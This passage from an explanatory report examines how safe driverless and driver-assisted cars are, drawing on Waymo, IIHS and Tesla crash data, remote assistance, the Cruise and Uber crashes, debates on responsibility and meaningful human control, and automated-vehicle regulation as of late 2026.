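If people are poor supervisors, one answer is to stop asking them to supervise, an option Victor and colleagues also considered. The developer of a Level 4 system must then build and test it on the assumption that no human will intervene.

With no driver, the share of dangerous failures that go uncorrected, $m$ in the earlier formula, is 1. Engineers can't rely on a driver to make a hazard "normally controllable", so the same fault may need software of a higher integrity level. The road record also becomes easier to interpret because it no longer includes a driver's corrections.

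This is a good argument for building software that can drive alone, but not for removing the driver from cars whose software can't, since even a driver who catches only half of the failures still helps. Whether a given system is ready depends on its crash record, and only Waymo has published enough mileage for a detailed comparison.

### 271 million miles

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but treat the human crash rate as exact.

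| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so any serious doubt has to be about the human benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and state mileage figures for the same counties, leaving out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

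For the any-injury figure, Waymo also allows for crashes that police never hear about. NHTSA estimates that these are 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which makes human drivers look worse. Without that correction the reduction is still large:

$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77 \times 0.68} \approx 74\%$$

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes a city's streets safer, but a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having newer cars explains little of the gap between Waymo and the average driver. Nobody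 has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The smaller improvement makes sense if many of those 88 crashes involved another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which software has a limited ability to prevent.

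Waymo employees wrote this comparison, but anyone can download the crash list and mileage. The method also appeared in a journal at an earlier stage, in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

### The insurers' check

For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety started from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Many of these describe trivial contacts that a person would never report, such as a scrape under the car on the way into a parking lot. The researchers read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent of the 736 incidents across all companies from July 2021 to December 2024.

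Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, though that result could be due to chance.

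The check supports Waymo's main claim, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Waymo compares its cars with drivers on the dense streets where it does most of its business, while the institute used the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90 percent lower than that of human drivers by Waymo's method and about 76 percent lower by the institute's. For crashes of all severities there, the institute found a reduction of only 35 percent.

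Some results are based on too little data to use. Waymo reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists. The institute found a rate of cyclist crashes slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only three crashes. The institute's data also end in 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of its present mileage.

The check is also not fully independent. Teoh and Kidd once wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, and they had to get the mileage from Waymo because no federal rule requires companies to report it. But they judged the crashes themselves, and they acknowledge the limits. Nearly half the Waymos in their 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt. They also write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't alone make a driverless service safe. The institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer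 than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The result can't be generalized to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. It can therefore cover every company that files reports, but it can't show who crashes more often.

### What the figures can't yet show about deaths

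Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately, and data from Teoh and colleagues show why. Human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's having none over that distance is therefore weak evidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

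Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had been involved in only one, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, but with two the result would be borderline. A single crash can therefore change the conclusion, even if no software could have prevented it. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the one death reported between June 2025 and May 2026 was of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

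### What a remote helper does

A driverless car can still request help from a person. Suppose a Waymo comes to a street where cones and a parked lorry leave it unclear which lane is open. The software can't choose a path, so the car slows or stops and sends a question to an operations centre. A helper there looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and a view of what its sensors have detected. The helper may answer the question, for example by marking the left lane as closed, or suggest a route around the lorry. The car still controls its own steering and braking, and it can reject a suggestion that conflicts with what it detects.

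This is remote assistance, and the car drives itself throughout. In remote driving, a person elsewhere works the steering, brakes and accelerator over a wireless link. The difference matters because pictures take time to reach the operator, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to return. If the network alone adds half a second, a car at 9 mph travels two metres in that time, before the operator's command can take effect. For a stationary car waiting for advice, delay only lengthens the wait, but the car may block a fire engine or be hit from behind in the meantime.

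Remote assistance shares a weakness with the takeover request because the car sends either request only when its software detects that it needs help. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the car may drive on without alerting a helper. Waymo describes remote assistance as a source of context in uncommon situations and says an outside audit found that its programme follows good industry practice. Its safety page does not give response times or the number of cars per helper.

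The staffing a fleet needs depends on how often cars ask. If $N$ cars each send $r$ requests an hour, and each request takes $s$ hours to answer, the average number of helpers at work is:

$$H = N\,r\,s$$

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car needs help once every two hours, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds to answer. About four helpers are busy at any moment, so a team of ten (one helper per 100 cars) seems ample, but only if the cars need help at different times.

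### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. The company suspended its service that evening. By Waymo's account, its software was designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a human helper to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

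The invented fleet shows how quickly this can happen. If each car now requests help after every ten minutes of driving, the work requires 50 helpers, and the ten on duty can answer only 1,200 requests an hour. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't send new requests, but by then each car spends about 40 minutes of every 50 waiting.

Human drivers also cope badly with junctions where the traffic lights are out, but they decide when to go without queuing for someone else's confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so the software has to be right more often by itself.

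### The Cruise crash

The crash that ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, happened on October 2, 2023, also in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to the recall Cruise later filed, its software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Moving out of traffic is a sensible response to a scrape along the door and may well be part of a minimal risk manoeuvre, but here the manoeuvre itself did harm. A driver who had just hit somebody would usually have known not to move before finding out where that person was, but nobody in the car could check.

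The company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road. In 2024 it accepted an NHTSA consent order with a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December. Teoh and colleagues name this crash and the one in Tempe as the two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down a company's programme.

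Regulators depend more on such reports when there is no driver, because nobody in the car can give a separate account. The people who know most about the crash are employees of the company, which also has the most to lose from it.

### Passing school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin reported around 20 violations, many recorded by cameras on its buses.

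Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall of about 3,000 cars in December. The Austin district reported further violations after the update, and the federal inquiries continued.

In a supervised car, a driver who saw the flashing lights could have braked. Robotaxi passengers have no brake pedal, and the car is often empty. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, but they make that error independently, whereas a weakness in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs the same version. However, one successful update corrects the whole fleet, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

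None of these violations injured a child, so they don't appear in the crash comparisons. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly do something that will eventually hurt someone. People outside the company played a large part in finding this fault. Teoh and colleagues also mention an open NTSB investigation into a separate incident, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

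### Tesla with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis seem to offer a direct test of what a human supervisor adds. When the service began in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor employed by Tesla rode in the front of each car, ready to stop it. Tesla began running cars without monitors on January 22, 2026.

| | With monitors, to January 2026 | Without monitors, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
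| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | 57,000 | About 83,000 |

*Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate for the monitored cars. The figures for the driverless cars come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla that draws on reports to NHTSA. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the cars did better after the monitors were removed. But with so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance. The software, cities and hours of service also changed. Above all, as Electrek points out, Tesla hasn't published how often monitors prevented a crash, so nobody can tell how the earlier software would have done alone.

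Tesla and its critics have both read too much into these records. The company told investors in July that its unsupervised cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. But it reported three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla counts as "notable". Motorhead writes that crashes surged in August and September, when there were 15. If both mileage figures are right, though, the fleet drove about 1.6 million miles in those last ten weeks, and its crash rate fell from roughly one per 42,000 miles to one per 107,000.

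Grzelewski's article also puts Tesla's crash rate at nearly four times that of human drivers. Tesla's reports include many minor bumps, so this comparison has the problem that Teoh and colleagues tried to solve by reading each crash description. Tesla had redacted all of its descriptions until May 2026, when it released the first 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes.

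Several crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Tesla lets remote staff take the controls, while other companies' staff usually only advise, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025 a car in Austin wouldn't move forward, and its human monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Motorhead counts five such crashes, and in at least four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 involves a remote operator driving.

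Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Electrek (2026) finds this notable, but an intervention that goes well produces no crash report. Tesla doesn't disclose the total number of remote interventions, so the failure rate could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. The reports also don't reliably record who was driving. All five list the automated system as engaged, and two don't mark a remote operator, although their written descriptions mention one.

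Tesla has since gone further with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board could take over in an emergency. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes by mid-November, four in driverless cars in Austin and four in supervised versions with controls. One driverless car was hit from behind in traffic, so that crash is weak evidence about its software. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified a vehicle without traditional controls, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

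### Where the human work goes

A driverless car eliminates the two driver's tasks that people performed worst in the experiments: watching the road for hours in case something goes wrong, and taking control within seconds when it does. Most of the driver's other tasks move to people outside the car.

| Task | Supervised car | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Making sense of a confusing scene | Driver | Remote helper, if the car asks |
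| Deciding that conditions are unsuitable | Driver | Company staff, who can suspend the service |
| Noticing a mistake the car keeps making | Driver | Engineers, regulators and the public |
| Checking on people after a crash | Driver | Remote staff, passengers and passers-by |

A remote helper is in some ways like Bainbridge's plant operator, because they have to understand a street they weren't watching a moment earlier. Their great advantage over a driver is that the car has usually stopped and can wait. Tesla's remote drivers lose part of that advantage as soon as they start moving the car.

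Deciding when conditions are suitable for automated driving may be the task that benefits most from moving from the driver to the company. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although NHTSA's data showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction. Waymo could take its whole fleet off those roads at once. The owner of a Level 2 car has to make that judgement alone, often without knowing what has gone wrong in other people's cars.

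## Who is responsible when supervision fails?

After a supervised car hits somebody, police and courts usually start with the person in the driver's seat, who is still legally the driver when the car is a Level 2 system. After the crash in Fairfield, the California Highway Patrol said that driver assistance doesn't relieve anyone of that responsibility, according to Digital Trends. But being legally responsible doesn't necessarily mean that the driver deserves the blame.

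### Foresight and control

A principle that goes back to Aristotle holds that people deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. Few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed without warning, but most would blame one who had heard them grinding for a month.

Learned software makes a car's mistakes harder to foresee. Tesla warned early users of FSD that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*). The warning gives drivers a good reason to keep watching, but it doesn't help them slow down before the particular junction where the car will go wrong.

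Drivers have less control over the outcome when they have little time to react. NHTSA's review of Autopilot includes a few frontal crashes in which even an attentive driver would have seen the hazard for less than two seconds. It's hard to see how a driver could deserve blame for failing to avoid those. In more than half of the frontal crashes that the agency could time, a driver who was watching could probably have braked. Whether the driver is to blame in the remaining crashes is arguable.

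A driver who is reading a phone can't brake for a hazard, but is usually still held responsible for choosing to pick up the phone. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash and is still to blame for having chosen to drive. This argument is much weaker for a driver whose mind drifts after half an hour in which nothing happens. It is weaker still for someone who was looking at the obstacle, like the drivers who crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track.

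The manufacturer may be a better candidate for blame, since it has months to think and records from a whole fleet. It can't predict one misread traffic light, but it can measure how often its software misreads them, and since Bainbridge's work it should expect some drivers to stop watching. It could deserve blame for selling a car with both problems, even if it didn't foresee any particular crash. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns can't predict what it will do, which leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. That gap is probably narrower for cars than his argument suggests, because a carmaker can foresee these general risks.

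### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to remain answerable for what the weapons did. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which researchers have since applied to cars.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. Somebody walking across the road is a reason to slow down, whether or not there is a crosswalk. Uber's test car in Tempe failed this condition because its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

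The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. The Tempe operator had accepted the job of supervising, but she is unlikely to have known that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, and the engineers who wrote that rule were not in the car.

Neither condition requires a driver to hold the steering wheel, and a Level 2 car can fail both even when the driver does. A driverless taxi could meet both if it responded properly to what matters on the road and someone at the company understood the taxi and took responsibility for it.

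Suryana and colleagues used the two conditions of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, to analyse 103 interviews with drivers who used Autopilot or FSD Beta. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and covered trust, everyday use and moments when drivers had felt unsafe. The interviewers never explained meaningful human control, so they didn't prompt drivers to talk in its terms. Tracking failed because of technical limits, bad weather and poor roads, and where the system's technical performance didn't match what satisfied the driver. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and which system they used.

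The volunteers came largely from Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The volunteers were probably better informed than most owners, so their uneven attention to the safety instructions is more worrying than it would be in a random sample. But interviews can't show how common the problem is.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports a smaller exercise with a harsher conclusion. At a workshop, 11 experts from research, industry and government agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. They separated "nominal liability", which a rule can assign to anyone, from real responsibility. Declaring drivers liable doesn't make them better able to respond, so the same kind of crash can happen again. The experts wanted repeated assessment of drivers and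 a safety certificate that covers each software update. The paper itself blurs the driver's role at the two levels. It says Level 3 drivers must stay vigilant at all times, although the purpose of Level 3 is to remove that requirement, and new owners could also make this mistake.

The tracing condition is easy to meet formally. A buyer who taps "accept" on a warning screen has taken on responsibility without necessarily understanding the system. But if tracing required someone to understand every weight in the network, not even the people who trained it would meet the condition. A workable standard would have to lie in between, such as knowing where the system tends to fail and what to do when it does. A course could teach this, and an examiner could test it.

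### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots and paid less attention to how years of automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand.

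Some experimental evidence supports this. Suryana and colleagues cite several studies in which people held the drivers of partially automated cars disproportionately accountable, even when the system's limits had left the drivers little chance to respond.

A driver who ignores a clear duty arguably deserves the blame. The owner of a Level 2 car has seen the warnings, chosen to switch the system on, and can put the phone down at any time, while a pedestrian put at risk had no choice in the matter. Excusing the driver would also remove one of the few incentives to keep watching the road.

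This reply is convincing when the operator was using a phone or watching a film, but much less so when the operator's attention wandered. A duty that most people can't perform for an hour is a poor basis for blame, however clearly the manual states it. Elish's argument also applies when the operator is at fault, because it concerns who else escapes blame when the operator is so easy to blame.

### Tempe and the Florida Keys in court

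In March 2019 prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the death of Elaine Herzberg. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, on terms it didn't disclose.

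Only the operator, the person nearest the crash, was prosecuted, although the NTSB had named Uber's weak oversight and poor risk assessment among the contributing causes. This closely matches what Elish describes. But the operator was paid to watch the road and spent a third of the drive looking down, so the reply to Elish fits too. The two views conflict only if blaming Uber more means blaming her less. Because of her plea, no jury decided whether she was to blame for the death.

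A jury had to divide the fault in the Benavides case. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla in August 2025 and the other 67 percent to McGee, who had settled separately.

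The jury valued the harm at about $129 million. Tesla's third of that was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $243 million. Tesla therefore owed most of the damages, even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. The crumple zone did not protect Tesla here, but that result took more than six years and a costly lawsuit.

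Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the two sides disagree mainly about foresight and control. Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies any defect, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. At the trial it stressed that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs answer that he had been misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). If they are right, Tesla made it harder for McGee to foresee the crash and can't rely fully on his failure to do so.

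Others have taken sides in the appeal because the verdict could affect later cases. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say it could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*), while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers says such verdicts push companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total to about $172 million if it were based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, but would change nothing if it were based on the full $129 million. The appeal was still pending in November 2026. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of makers of driver-assistance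 systems stalled in committee in March, though its sponsor can bring it back.

### What the law requires in late 2026

| Rules | What the maker must do | What the person must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Certify its own cars, report crashes, recall defects | Follow state law, which holds a Level 2 driver responsible | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Answer for how an authorised car drives itself | Take over when asked | Passed, with the main parts planned for 2027 |
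| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Show that there is no unreasonable risk, monitor the cars, record data | Respond to the car, if the system relies on a person | Not yet in force |
| European approval of Tesla's supervised system | Monitor the driver, submit updates for testing | Watch the road and answer for the driving | Provisional, in 12 EU countries |

No US agency approves driver assistance before it goes on sale. NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. The Autopilot recall shows that a design can be defective because it lets drivers stop paying attention too easily. State courts and juries decide blame and compensation. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, including remote assistance and safety cases, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs.

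The British Act shifts responsibility furthest. A company that gets a car authorised as self-driving is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge the user-in-charge over how the car drives itself. That protection ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, so the slowest drivers could become liable before they understand what is wrong. However, the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act compares the car with "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's figures. It also makes it a crime to market a car as self-driving without authorisation. It doesn't protect Level 2 drivers. In June 2025 the government planned to start pilot taxi services in spring 2026 and fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

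The UN rules also leave out assisted systems such as Tesla's. A UN forum adopted the rules in two versions on June 24, 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that belong to a 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals, while the United States, China and Canada voted for a version under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. Under a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), the 1958 countries have six months to object. Blocking the regulation would take objections from 13 of the 62, which seems unlikely because more than half of them voted in June, all in favor.

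In the autumn, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed changing what the regulation requires of a "fallback user", the person who takes over. This person would have to show an appropriate response to the handover, but would no longer have to touch the steering wheel. The car could also take control back from somebody who was driving unsafely. The proposal fits the takeover experiments, in which drivers got their hands to the wheel well before they understood the scene. Japan warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a crash or find its cause if the car uses an end-to-end model, and has asked the group to consider special requirements for such systems.

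The EU is deciding whether to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised, which still needs a driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on April 10, 2026, under UN Regulation 171 and Article 39 of an EU law. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* describes Article 39 as an exemption for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules. Eleven other countries have recognised the approval, most recently Italy on November 19, but together the twelve hold 28.6 percent of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval across the EU needs the support of 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population. A committee may vote on December 15, and a rejection would also end the national approvals.

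Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry objected to the old name. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that the driver is legally responsible throughout, but that an authority tests each update before drivers receive it. This at least addresses the problem of cars changing without a check from outside the company.

The main dispute is about speeding. Tesla let drivers set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50 percent, then lowered this to 10 percent after talks with Germany. Sweden wanted the option removed. Countries that approved the system point out that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law (Clubic, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). That answer is legally complete but poor under the tracking condition, because a car that speeds on request responds to its driver's reasons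 and not to those of the people crossing the street.

### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

All these rules depend on somebody finding out what happened in a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if Level 2 assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In September 2026, news outlets reported that Electrek had matched two of Tesla's reports to fatal crashes.

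In the first, on October 6, 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. One semitrailer clipped it and pushed it into another, killing the driver. On October 31, just after 3 a.m., another Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a Ford pickup hit it from behind. That driver also died. Both reports list driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating area, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

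Those fields matter because the two most likely explanations require different fixes. If the cars braked for nothing, Tesla needs to fix its perception software. If they stopped because the driver had fallen ill or asleep, the monitoring worked, and the question is whether the car could have reached the hard shoulder. The software version would show whether Autopilot or FSD was involved, and whether other cars still run the same release. Tesla has told NHTSA that it holds the event recorder, telemetry and video from the Mesa crash, according to Phonandroid's *Une Tesla pile sur l'autoroute et tue son conducteur*. Neither driver in the 2025 crashes can tell the authorities what happened. The driver of a Tesla that braked suddenly and set off an eight-car pileup in San Francisco in 2022 was able to tell them that FSD had caused the braking (CNN, 2023, *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist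 tech, government data reveals*).

Even "Verified Engaged" doesn't prove that the software was driving at the moment of the crash. The driver may have taken over in the 30 seconds before it, and at 70 mph a car travels more than 900 metres in that time. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* makes this point about a Tesla that crossed a median in August 2026. The redactions can therefore make the software seem either more or less responsible than it was.

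Outsiders can't work out much from the totals either. Electrek counts 4,669 such reports from Tesla since 2019, 69 of them marked as fatal, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*. Without software versions and the miles driven on each, they can't tell whether an update made the cars safer. Some reports also reach the public late. The report on a May 31 crash that killed three people near Naples, Florida, appeared among the September filings. In Europe, RDW sealed its safety review of FSD at Tesla's request, so the public can't read the reasons for an approval that eleven other countries have recognised.

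### The makers' case for confidentiality

In a 2025 court case over access to these records, Tesla argued that rivals could use the software versions to judge how well each release performs. This is a real commercial interest, because a competitor could learn which approaches work without paying for the testing. Crash descriptions may also identify victims, and raw counts can mislead because some companies learn about a much larger share of their crashes than others do. The redactions hide the details from the public but not from NHTSA, which can still investigate.

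Suppliers separately object to the amount of data that the new UN rules may make cars record. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that keeping non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate the vehicles. That objection doesn't justify hiding data that a company already has.

The strongest of these arguments is that NHTSA sees everything, but a regulator with the full record can still miss things. For example, a school district's cameras helped expose Waymo's failure to stop for school buses. It is also hard to see how disclosing a software version that was already a year old when reporters asked about it would cause commercial harm.

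Openness can help manufacturers, too. After the crash in Katy, Texas, local authorities first said that the driver assistance had been engaged. Campbell reports that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which disabled FSD, and the car was going more than 70 mph. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing both the driver and Tesla. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had already posted a similar account of the accelerator on X in June. Since Tesla can evidently publish such details when it wants to, it is harder to accept that they must stay secret in other fatal crashes.

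A company could give the full record to independent investigators, who would publish the cause of the crash but not the code. The NTSB does this for the few road crashes it investigates. The British Act provides for similar inspectors, whose job is to find out why an automated vehicle was involved in an incident, not to decide who was to blame.
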